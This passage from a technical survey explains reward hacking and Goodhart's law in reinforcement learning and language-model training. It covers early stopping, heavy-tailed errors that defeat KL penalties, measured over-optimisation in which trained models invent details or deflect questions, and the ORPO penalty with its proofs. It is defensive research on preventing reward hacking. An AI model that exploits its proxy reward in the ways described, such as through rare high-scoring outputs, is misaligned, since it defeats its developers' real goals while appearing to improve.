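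The left side is the proxy gained per unit of distance. To see why the rule works, consider the direction of the next step. The true return falls if this direction is more than 90 degrees from the true reward. Since the true reward can lie up to $\theta$ away from the proxy, a fall is possible exactly when the step is more than $90^\circ-\theta$ away from the proxy. Writing that condition in terms of cosines gives the inequality. (The paper's pseudocode prints the inequality the wrong way round, but its theorem and corollary have it right.)

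In the chatbot example, the proxy rises by 6.16 per unit of distance before the boundary and by 0.71 after it. With $\theta$ set to the true angle, the threshold is 2.38, so training stops at the boundary, where the rate falls below the threshold and the true return is highest. Any $\theta$ above 6.6 degrees would also have stopped training there. With $\theta$ set to 5 degrees, training would have continued to the flattering policy.

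Karwowski and colleagues prove that the return cannot fall before the stopping point under any reward within the bound on the angle. If the proxy return gained per unit of distance never increases along the path, the stopping point also has the highest worst-case return of any policy on the path. But if the designer underestimates the angle, the true return may fall as far as it would have without the stopping rule. In general, the designer can't derive the bound from the correlation on the reference policy's behaviour, because the angle also depends on rewards for behaviour that the reference policy never shows.

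In the experiments, early stopping with the correct angle prevented every drop but lost a considerable amount of true reward. These results are for a training method that adds a bonus for randomness. The other method tested gave similar results.

| Environment | Average true reward lost | Median lost |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 44% |
| Grid with a rewarded path | 41% | 36% |
| Plain grid | 29% | 21% |
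| Tree | 20% | 10% |
| Random environment | 10% | 0.1% |

The rule guards against every reward within the angle, so it stops too early for most of them, which would have kept rising. If the true rewards for accurate and flattering answers were 1 and 3 instead of 3 and 1, flattering answers would be the right policy, and stopping at the boundary would give a true return of 2.07 instead of 3.

Early stopping can only choose among the policies that training passes through. Karwowski and colleagues therefore also derive a training objective that finds the best worst-case policy in the whole polytope. It assumes that the true reward is within $\theta$ of the proxy and has the same projected length, and it maximises

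$$J(\pi,\tilde R)-\tan(\theta)\,\|\tilde R\|\,\|\mu_\perp\|$$

where $\mu_\perp$ is the part of the projected occupancy vector perpendicular to the proxy. The penalty applies to changes in behavior that don't raise the proxy, because a reward at the edge of the uncertainty set could count them as losses. The worst-case return is concave in the occupancy measure, so a local maximum is also a global one. In the chatbot example, the best worst-case policy is again the 7/15 and 8/15 mixture. The paper's experiments test the stopping rule and not this objective.

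### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy as the true reward plus an error. It shows that the usual KL penalty can fail when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of $t$.

Their Theorem 1 says that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then some policy reaches any chosen proxy return, however high, at a KL divergence as small as one likes. To construct one, pick a very high threshold $t$ and raise the total probability of outcomes above it to $c/t$, for some constant $c$. Since these outcomes score at least $t$, they add about $c$ or more to the average. The KL divergence is approximately

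$$\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{c/t}{\Pr_{\text{ref}}(\text{proxy}>t)}$$

Under a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the whole expression goes to zero as the threshold rises.

For example, suppose the reference policy produces a proxy reward above $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$, for $t\ge 1$. Its proxy reward then exceeds 10,000 once in a trillion responses. A new policy that exceeds 10,000 once in a thousand responses, and is otherwise unchanged, raises the average proxy reward from 1.5 to 16.5, with a KL divergence of only about 0.02. If the proxy were normal with the same standard deviation, this gain would require a KL divergence of at least 150. If the extreme scores are errors, the true return barely changes, because 999 of every 1,000 responses are drawn as before. The chi-squared divergence of the new policy is about a million, so a penalty on that divergence would be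 far larger than a KL penalty with the same coefficient.

Kwa and colleagues call this outcome, in which the proxy return grows without limit while the true return is no better than the reference policy's, catastrophic Goodhart. They extend the result to language models, where each token extends the text and the reward depends only on the finished response. But they prove only that such policies exist. Training may find other policies that score just as well on the proxy and also raise the true return. They think that when the penalty has a fixed weight, both the proxy return and the KL divergence will probably grow.

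Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that capping a Rényi divergence of any order above 1, instead of KL, restores a bound on the expected reward for a class of heavy tails. This class includes tails heavier than any exponential but excludes power laws like the one in the example. The Rényi divergence equals KL at order 1 and the logarithm of 1 plus the chi-squared divergence at order 2.

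Light-tailed errors can be harmless. Kwa and colleagues show that weakening the KL penalty raises the expected true reward without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward is light-tailed and has no upper limit. They prove a similar result for selecting only outcomes above a proxy threshold, so the tails also matter without a KL penalty. This second result requires the error's tail to fall faster than every exponential, as a normal distribution's does.

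They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. Scores on 16,000 responses from a chat model looked roughly normal. The results on random text were less clear for the larger model but consistent with a light tail. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1 percent of responses would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35. The search covered a tiny part of the possible text, and light-tailed scores suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

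### When the error depends on the true reward

The benign results assume that the error is independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues say this assumption seems to fail in practice, and they give an example in which a seemingly mild violation is enough to break the results. The true reward is standard normal. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy is right on average at every level of the true reward, and its correlation with the true reward is about 0.52. But the highest proxy scores come almost entirely from large errors, which occur only when the true reward is at most 1. As selection gets stricter, the average true reward therefore levels off. The paper gives the limit as 0, but for these distributions it is 1, because among the outcomes with errors, those with a true reward near 1 are the most likely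 to pass a high threshold.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguished a weak Goodhart's law, in which over-optimising the proxy is useless, from a strong one, in which it is harmful. They proved that which one applies depends on the tail of the error distribution. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that the error is independent of the true reward. In their benign case, the correlation between proxy and true reward among selected outcomes goes to zero while the true reward keeps rising.

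Majka and El-Mhamdi show that optimisation can remain benign even when the true reward and the proxy's error are dependent. If the two are jointly normal and the error has the smaller variance, the true reward still rises in proportion to the selection threshold. The correlation between proxy and true reward vanishes as the threshold rises because the selected scores span a narrow range. With an overall correlation of 0.9, the correlation among outcomes more than 3 standard deviations above the proxy's mean is only about 0.48, although these outcomes are excellent. A weaker correlation among the top scores therefore doesn't by itself show that optimisation has become harmful.

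Their harmful case has an exponentially distributed true reward and a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest when the true reward is smallest. Two parameters, $\eta$ and $b$, set the error's scale and how fast its tail falls. With $\eta=0.1$ and $b=4$, the correlation between proxy and true reward is 0.997. The formulas give the following results as selection becomes stricter.

| Proxy reward above | Share of reference outcomes | Average true reward |
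|---|---|---|
| No threshold | All | 1 |
| 10 | 1 in 20,000 | 10.7 |
| 15 | 1 in 1.6 million | 8.5 |
| 20 | 1 in 8 million | 0.4 |
| 25 | 1 in 16 million | 0.006 |

Selection works very well at first, because high scores usually come from high true rewards. Past a threshold of about 15, large errors become the more common cause of a high score, and the true reward falls toward its minimum of zero. A designer who tested the proxy on a million outcomes would probably not have seen this happen. The example is only one construction, and Majka and El-Mhamdi leave open the case in which both the true reward and the error are heavy-tailed.

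### Over-optimisation in language models

Measuring the true reward of a language model is expensive because it requires fresh human judgments at every stage of training. Gao and colleagues avoided this by replacing human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treating its scores, the gold reward, as the true reward. They used labels from this model to train smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised language models against these proxies.

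They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold reward rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the curves that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

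The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted separately for each method. In the best-of-n formula, $\alpha$ is the initial slope, $\beta$ controls the decline and the peak is at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n=60{,}000$. Larger proxy models and more training data generally gave better gold scores. The proxy cannot simply be the true reward plus independent normal noise, because the gold reward would then have kept rising instead of falling. Kwa and colleagues, who found light tails in the reward models they tested, suggest that the errors in Gao and colleagues' proxies depended on the true reward.

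Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold reward at a given KL divergence. It only made training settle earlier on the same curve, much like early stopping, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on training settings. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar gain, so a KL limit that suits one method may not suit the other. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model.

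The rise and fall still occurs with newer methods. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions, using an inexpensive language model to score each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger model from another company also graded answers to a separate set of questions. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score on the same answers rose to 72 percent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. Hiding a random half of the criteria at each training step reduced this fall to about 16 points. The stronger judge also makes mistakes, and a bias that grew as the model's style changed could make its score fall while the training judge's rose, though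 a constant bias could not.

The true reward doesn't always fall when a proxy is optimised. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three families of models and found that the gold reward levelled off while the proxy kept rising. Between 41 and 66 percent of the proxy gain had no matching gain in gold reward. Models can still have serious faults when their average gold reward is level. The study used two proxies, neither of which checked facts. One rewarded confident detail, and models trained on it invented details about nonexistent things in at least 97 percent of tests. The other rewarded displays of diligence, and models trained on it deflected 67 to 98 percent of factual questions.

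In the theoretical model of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. Yet even with little information, some proxy improves on the starting level if the optimisation is weak enough.

How much optimisation a proxy can support depends on the data behind it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model responses whose true rewards are independent and normal, with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a designer has $M$ comparisons between pairs of responses and allows a KL divergence of $K$, the gain in true reward is at most

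$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond a certain point, a larger KL allowance brings no further gain without more data, and the allowance should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gain followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely. A plain $\log M$ fitted the smallest proxy almost as well, but growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$ fitted much worse. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled responses that approximates training with a KL penalty, and they leave tests with actual policy training to future work.

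## Penalising departure from the reference policy

A correlated proxy is least reliable on behavior that the reference policy rarely produces. One remedy is to train on the proxy but subtract a penalty for moving toward such behavior. Laidlaw and colleagues work out how large the penalty must be for any remaining proxy gain to imply a gain in true reward. They derive their training method, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), from that result.

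### The bound and its proof

Their Theorem 5.1 applies to any r-correlated proxy $\tilde R$ and any policy $\pi$ that meets the coverage condition, meaning that the reference policy sometimes visits everything $\pi$ visits. It states that

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R}\ \ge\ \frac1r\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}})}\right)$$

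The left side is the gain in true return over the reference policy, in standard deviations of the true reward. The brackets contain the gain in proxy return, in standard deviations of the proxy, and a penalty that grows with the chi-squared divergence. A designer can estimate everything on the right except $r$ without observing the true reward.

The proof starts by normalising both rewards. Let $Z$ be the true reward minus its average under the reference policy, divided by $\sigma_R$, and let $\tilde Z$ be the same for the proxy. Under the reference policy, both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their product averages $r$. Now split the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder:

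$$\tilde Z=rZ+U$$

The remainder $U$ has mean 0 under the reference policy, and its variance is $1+r^2-2r\cdot r=1-r^2$. Its average under the new policy is $\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}[L\,U]$, where $L$ is the density ratio. Since $U$ averages zero under the reference policy, replacing $L$ with $L-1$ changes nothing. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares, then gives

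$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[U]=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\big[(L-1)\,U\big]\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\big[(L-1)^2\big]\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\big[U^2\big]}=\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}})\,(1-r^2)}$$

The normalised proxy gain equals $r\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[Z]+\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[U]$. Subtracting the largest possible value of $\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[U]$ leaves a lower bound on $r\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[Z]$, and dividing by $r$ completes the proof. Liu and colleagues later tightened the bound by also using what the proxy gain implies about $L$.

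The three-outcome chatbot from earlier illustrates the bound. Its proxy has a correlation of 0.92 with the true reward. Its reference policy gives a poor answer 49.5 percent of the time, gives a good answer 49.5 percent of the time, and exploits the proxy 1 percent of the time. Gains below are in standard deviations.

| New policy | Chi-squared divergence | Proxy gain | Penalty | Guaranteed true gain | Actual true gain |
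|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a good answer | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 1.01 |
| Always an exploit | 99 | 2.86 | 3.79 | −1.01 | −0.99 |
| 92.4% good, 7.6% exploits | 1.31 | 1.08 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.86 |

The bound is almost exact for the policy that always exploits. The policy in the last row has the highest guaranteed gain. It exploits more than seven times as often as the reference policy, because the designer can't infer from the correlation alone that exploits are bad. The penalty only keeps exploits rare enough that they can't cancel the gain from good answers.

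### The training objective

Multiplying the right side of the theorem by $r\sigma_{\tilde R}$ and dropping the reference policy's proxy return, which is a constant, gives the ORPO objective:

$$\max_\pi\ J(\pi,\tilde R)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}})}\qquad\text{with}\qquad\lambda=\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

In the chatbot example, $\lambda$ is about 0.40. A stronger correlation allows a smaller coefficient, and with $r=1$ the penalty disappears.

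The guaranteed gain for the reference policy is zero. A policy that maximises the objective therefore has a guaranteed gain of at least zero, so it can't be reward hacking. Training may not find the maximum, but the designer can estimate the guaranteed gain of the policy it produces. If the guaranteed gain is above zero, the true return has risen.

This depends on knowing something about $r$. A designer who knows only that $r$ is at least 0.5 can use 0.5 in the formula, because the penalty is then at least as large as it needs to be. Setting $\lambda=\sigma_{\tilde R}$ would be enough for every positive correlation, but no policy could then score higher than the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of coefficients in their experiments.

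The theorem compares the new policy with the reference policy, which may be far from the best. If the reference policy is within $\epsilon$ standard deviations of the best true return, a corollary shows that the new policy falls short of that return by at most $\epsilon$ minus its guaranteed gain, in the same units.

### Why weak proxies don't get a better guarantee

The factor $1/r$ looks wrong at first. With $r=0.1$ it multiplies the bracket by 10, as if a worse proxy gave a better guarantee.

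The factor appears because a weak proxy changes little when the true reward changes. At $r=0.1$, raising the true reward by one standard deviation adds only 0.1 to the proxy. So if the proxy has risen by 0.1 more than the remainder $U$ can account for, the true reward must have risen by one standard deviation. But $U$ can account for a larger rise when the proxy is weaker.

Lemma A.2 makes this precise. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to $\tilde Z$ alone shows that the normalised proxy gain is at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. This is also why no policy can beat the reference policy when $\lambda=\sigma_{\tilde R}$. Substituting that maximum into the theorem gives

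$$\text{guaranteed true gain}\ \le\ \frac{1-\sqrt{1-r^2}}{r}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}})}$$

The fraction is 0.05 at $r=0.1$, 0.27 at $r=0.5$ and 0.63 at $r=0.9$. For small $r$ it is about $r/2$. So a policy with a chi-squared divergence of 1 can have a guaranteed gain of at most 0.05 standard deviations if the correlation is 0.1. For any single policy, with its proxy gain and divergence held fixed, the bound also rises with $r$, as differentiating it shows. (The paper's prose calls the bound decreasing in $r$, but the lemma's factor increases.)

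### When the bound is too cautious

There may be no policy for which Theorem 5.1 guarantees a gain above zero. This happens when the reference policy already maximises the proxy, or when the only way to improve is to visit something the reference policy never visits. Lemma A.3 shows that, for every $r$ between 0 and 1, there are also environments where a covered policy improves both rewards but the bound never exceeds zero.

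Their construction is simplest at $r=0.5$, where it can describe a chatbot that receives two kinds of prompt. Two thirds of the prompts have an answer, and the reference policy answers them well half the time and poorly the other half. The rest are unanswerable, and the chatbot always declines them.

| Outcome | Probability under the reference policy | Proxy reward | True reward | Another possible true reward |
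|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Poor answer | 1/3 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Unanswerable prompt | 1/3 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Always giving good answers raises the true return by 0.82 standard deviations and the proxy return by 0.41. But the penalty is 0.71, so the guaranteed gain is −0.60. A smaller shift toward good answers doesn't help, because the gain and the penalty shrink in proportion. ORPO would therefore leave the policy unchanged.

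The alternative reward in the last column also has a correlation of 0.5 with the proxy, but it gives poor answers a higher value than good ones. Caution is reasonable here because a designer who knows only the correlation can't rule out this reward, and any change to the answers lowers the return under one of the two rewards. Improving on the reference policy would require more information about the true reward.

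Lemma A.4 gives the opposite case. For every $r$, there is an environment where maximising the bound also maximises the true return. Suppose that prompts are easy or hard, equally often, and that the reference policy gives good and bad answers equally often to both. The proxy is 1 for a good answer and −1 for a bad one. The true reward is $r$ times the proxy, plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ on easy prompts or minus the same amount on hard ones. The correlation is $r$, but the policy can't change the prompts, so everything it can affect is in the proxy. Always giving good answers has the highest guaranteed gain, which is positive, and also the highest true return. (The environment printed in the paper works only for $r$ above 0.5, because the calculation of its divergence is off by a factor of two.)

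So whether the bound leaves room for improvement depends on how much of the proxy's variation the policy can control. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) ran a related test in small grid-shaped environments. It checked whether any penalty weight would rank a policy trained on the true reward above both the safe reference policy and a policy that hacked the observed reward. With a KL penalty on occupancy measures, no weight did so in any of ten runs in two of the environments. In the other two, the share of runs with a suitable weight ranged from none to all, depending on the environment and on how the agents chose their actions.

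To see how this can happen, suppose, with invented numbers, that the safe policy has a proxy return of 0, the good policy 2 and the hacking policy 5, and that the divergence is 1 for the good policy and 2 for the hacking policy. The good policy beats the safe one only if the weight is below 2, and beats the hacking one only if the weight is above 3, so no weight makes it the best of the three. If the hacking policy's divergence were 4 instead, any weight between 1 and 2 would work. A penalty of this kind can separate the good policy from the hacking one only if hacking takes the policy much further from the reference policy than genuine improvement does. However, the test ranked only three fixed policies, so ORPO might still have found a fourth that improved on the safe one.

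### Why the penalty applies to occupancy measures

It would be easier to compare the two policies' action probabilities in each state and average the differences over the states visited. Theorem A.5 shows that a penalty of this kind can fail however it is scaled. The counterexample has four states. An agent can't leave states 1, 2 or 4, but in state 3 it can stay or move to state 4.

| State | True reward | Proxy reward | Reference policy's share of time |
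|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | $(1+r)/4$ |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | $(1+r)/4$ |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | $(1-r)/4$ |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | $(1-r)/4$ |

The proxy and true rewards agree in states 1 and 2 and disagree in states 3 and 4, and the share of time spent in each state makes their correlation exactly $r$. The reference policy leaves state 3 with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The new policy is identical except that it leaves state 3 with twice that probability. It therefore spends more time in state 4, which raises the proxy return and lowers the true return by the same amount.

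With $r=0.5$ and ORPO's coefficient, the two kinds of chi-squared penalty compare as follows.

| Discount factor | Chance of leaving state 3 at each step | Proxy gain (and true loss) | Penalty on actions | Penalty on state occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% → 20% | 0.080 | 0.084 | 0.139 |
| 0.99 | 1% → 2% | 0.083 | 0.025 | 0.144 |
| 0.999 | 0.1% → 0.2% | 0.083 | 0.008 | 0.144 |

Doubling a tiny probability hardly changes the action probabilities, so the penalty on actions shrinks as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The damage doesn't shrink, because the agent has more steps on which it might leave and can never come back. From 0.99 on, the penalty on actions is smaller than the proxy gain, and the harmful policy beats the reference policy. The penalty on occupancy stays larger than the gain throughout. (The last column uses the time spent in each state, without regard to actions. Laidlaw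 and colleagues show that Theorem 5.1 also holds for this simpler measure if the rewards depend only on the state.)

The theorem covers every f-divergence, a family that includes KL and chi-squared, and every increasing function of the average divergence. It fixes the penalty first and then constructs an environment in which that penalty fails. A designer who already knows the environment could make the penalty on actions strong enough, but the required strength grows with the horizon. *SAT* (2026), which trains teams of language models, gives a bound that shows how fast. If the KL divergence between action probabilities is at most $\delta$ in every state, the shift in the states visited is at most

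$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\delta}{2}}$$

To keep this below 0.1, $\delta$ must be under about 0.00006 at $\gamma=0.9$ and under 0.0000005 at $\gamma=0.99$. Such a tight limit would also block most useful changes. Penalising departure in occupancy avoids this problem, because the policy can still change actions that have little effect on which states it visits.

Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulator of type 1 diabetes. The program chooses insulin doses, and the proxy prioritises the cost of insulin over the patient's health. One trained policy chose nearly the same doses as the reference policy, but slightly lower on average. Over time, the lower doses took the patient's typical glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

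When a chatbot's complete response counts as a single action, the two kinds of penalty are the same for every f-divergence (Lemma A.6). If instead each token is an action and the state is the text so far, the two KL divergences are equal up to a constant factor (Lemma A.7). This is because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text, so the logarithm of the density ratio is the sum of the logarithms of the token ratios.

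Lemma A.7 doesn't extend to chi-squared, because density ratios multiply along a response. Suppose a response has 1,000 independent tokens, and the chi-squared divergence on each is 0.01. These sum to 10, but the divergence between the distributions of whole responses is $1.01^{1000}-1$, or about 21,000. A designer who wants the guarantee of Theorem 5.1 for a chatbot therefore has to compare the distributions of whole responses.

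Lemma A.7 requires a deterministic environment and a single route to each state, but these conditions often don't hold for agents that act over many steps. A web search can return different results each time, and different series of commands can leave a computer's files in the same state. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the two kinds of penalty to diverge once developers trained language models on tool use and long conversations.

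### Chi-squared and KL divergence

The chi-squared divergence is the average of $L-1$, and KL is the average of $\log L$. Since $\log L$ never exceeds $L-1$, the chi-squared divergence is always at least as large as KL. ORPO uses the square root of the chi-squared divergence, which still grows much faster than KL. The table shows this for a new policy that always takes the same action.

| Probability of that behavior under the reference policy | Density ratio | KL divergence | Square root of chi-squared |
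|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 4.6 | 9.9 |
| 1 in a million | 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 1,000 |
| 1 in a trillion | $10^{12}$ | 27.6 | 1,000,000 |

The KL penalty increases by only 9.2 when a behavior is ten thousand times rarer under the reference policy. If the proxy overestimates the reward for that behavior by enough, training will favor it despite the penalty.

How much damage an error can do depends on which of the two divergences is limited. Write $e$ for the proxy's error, the proxy reward minus the true reward on a common scale. The argument that proved Theorem 5.1 also gives

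$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[e]-\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}[e]\ \le\ \sigma_e\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}})}$$

where $\sigma_e$ is the error's standard deviation under the reference policy. If $\sigma_e$ is 1 and the chi-squared divergence is at most 4, the average error can rise by at most 2, whatever the error's distribution. It only needs a finite variance. This is no extra demand, because the correlation between the proxy and the true reward is defined only if both have finite variance.

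The matching inequality for KL is among those that *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) sets out:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[e]\ \le\ D_{\text{KL}}(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}})+\log\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\big[\exp(e)\big]$$

This inequality is useful only if the average of $\exp(e)$ is finite. The average is finite for a normal distribution, but a heavy upper tail makes it infinite, and the inequality then gives no limit. That is why Kwa and colleagues could construct policies with an enormous proxy return and almost no KL divergence.

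A KL penalty can also be small when only a short part of a response changes. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) analyses training in which a model earns a reward when its final answer matches the majority of its own attempts. The KL penalty adds up over tokens, so the model can get the reward with the smallest penalty by changing the few tokens of the answer and leaving the long reasoning before it unchanged. Penalising the KL divergence in occupancy instead would make no difference, because the two KL divergences are equal for text. If the model used to give some answer 10 percent of the time and now always gives it, with the same reasoning, the KL divergence is 2.3 and the chi-squared divergence is 9.

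Chi-squared divergence also heavily penalises good behaviour that is rare under the reference policy. If an excellent strategy has a probability of one in a million under that policy and $r$ is 0.9, always using it incurs a penalty of about 436 standard deviations of the proxy. Few proxies would score the strategy highly enough to offset this. ORPO is therefore better suited to making a capable reference policy more consistent than to finding skills that policy almost never shows. A compromise is to penalise the sum of the two divergences, as *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) does in one variant of its method.

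### How ORPO trains a policy

A large environment has too many state-action pairs to count visits to each one, so ORPO estimates the density ratio with a second neural network, the discriminator. Each round of training has four steps.

1. Run the current policy and the reference policy and record what each one does.
2. Train the discriminator to tell which policy a recorded state-action pair came from.
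3. Subtract a penalty from the proxy reward of each pair the current policy visited, based on the discriminator's output.
4. Update the policy on these adjusted rewards with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far the policy can change in one update.

The discriminator outputs a number $d(s,a)$ for each pair, and its training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\big[\log(1+e^{-d(s,a)})\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log(1+e^{d(s,a)})\big]$$

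The first term favors high outputs on the current policy's pairs, and the second favors low outputs on the reference policy's pairs. Setting the derivative to zero for a single pair gives $e^{d}=\mu_\pi/\mu_{\text{ref}}$, so a perfectly trained discriminator outputs the logarithm of the density ratio. If the current policy visits a pair 50 times as often as the reference policy, the odds that an example of that pair came from the current policy are 50 to 1, and $e^d$ is 50.

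The adjusted reward comes from differentiating the ORPO objective. Raising $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ slightly increases $\chi^2$ at a rate of $2L(s,a)$, and therefore increases its square root at a rate of $L(s,a)/\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Apart from a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best, the reward for each pair becomes

$$R'(s,a)=\tilde R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\chi^2}}\big(L(s,a)-1\big)$$

with the discriminator supplying estimates of both $L$ and $\chi^2$. Take the ramp car that stands 1 percent of the time under the reference policy and 50 percent under the current one. Its density ratio for standing is 50, and $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is about 4.9. Each step spent standing costs it $9.9\lambda$, and each step spent moving earns it $0.1\lambda$. These amounts change as the policy does, which is why the discriminator has to keep training alongside it.

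The exponential in $e^d$ made training crash, so Laidlaw and colleagues limited the penalty on any one pair to a fixed range. Making the range ten times wider or narrower changed the results little. They also discarded the highest and lowest 1 percent of values when estimating $\chi^2$. Both changes weaken the link to the theorem, because the largest density ratios make chi-squared strict. If a policy exploits the proxy once in a thousand steps, all of its exploits can fall within the discarded 1 percent, although each one still incurs the limited penalty.

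Training the discriminator after the policy, rather than before it, made little difference in most of the environments tested, but in the pandemic simulator the results varied much more from run to run.

Laidlaw and colleagues checked the discriminator against exact density ratios in the diabetes simulator and found a good match. But Liu and colleagues report that the original ORPO code updates the discriminator too few times per round, which makes its density ratios inaccurate. They also report that the trained policies still visit some pairs the reference policy rarely or never visits. When they trained the discriminator more thoroughly and left the rest of ORPO unchanged, visits to pairs that the reference policy never reached fell significantly. Their bound on the average error in the density ratio shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the bound takes sixteen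 times as much data.

Chatbots trained on single responses don't need a discriminator, because the density ratio $L$ can be computed exactly from the probabilities the two models give a response. For these chatbots, Laidlaw and colleagues added a penalty directly to the PPO loss, $L+1/L-2$ for chi-squared and $\log L+1/L-1$ for KL. Each penalty is zero when the two models give a response the same probability and positive otherwise, and its average under the current policy equals the corresponding divergence.

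## Optimising for the worst reward the correlation allows

ORPO's penalty comes from a lower bound on the gain in true return, but a policy may exceed that bound under every reward with the stated correlation. Liu and colleagues instead compute the exact minimum, which is the lowest true return that any reward with that correlation could give the policy, and train the policy to maximise it.

### The set of possible rewards

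As before, $\tilde Z$ is the normalised proxy. The uncertainty set contains every reward function with mean $M$, standard deviation $V$ and correlation $r$ with the proxy, all measured over the reference policy's visits:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{corr}}=\left\{R:\ \mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}[R]=M,\ \ \mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\big[(R-M)^2\big]=V^2,\ \ \mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{R-M}{V}\,\tilde Z\right]=r\right\}$$

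The designer has to supply $r$, which is a problem of its own, but doesn't need to know $M$ or $V$. Changing $M$ adds the same constant to every policy's return, and changing $V$ multiplies every policy's gain over the reference policy by the same factor. Neither changes which policy is best, so Liu and colleagues set $M=0$ and $V=1$. Gains in true return are then measured in standard deviations of the true reward.

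For the three-outcome chatbot, the set contains exactly two reward functions. Each consists of three numbers, one for each kind of response, and has to meet three conditions. There are two solutions because the variance condition is quadratic.

| Outcome | Probability under the reference policy | Normalised proxy | Possible true reward: exploits are bad | Possible true reward: exploits are excellent |
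|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor answer | 0.495 | −0.99 | −0.99 | −0.84 |
| Good answer | 0.495 | 0.93 | 1.01 | 0.72 |
| Exploit | 0.01 | 2.86 | −0.99 | 6.28 |

The fourth column is the true reward from the earlier sections, normalised. In the last column, the rare response that the proxy scores so highly is the chatbot's best. A designer who knows only the correlation can't tell which of the two columns is right.

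With four kinds of outcome, the possible rewards would form a circle, and in a large environment they form a sphere in many dimensions. Rewards for anything the reference policy never visits can take any value, so the rest of this derivation assumes coverage.

### Finding the worst reward

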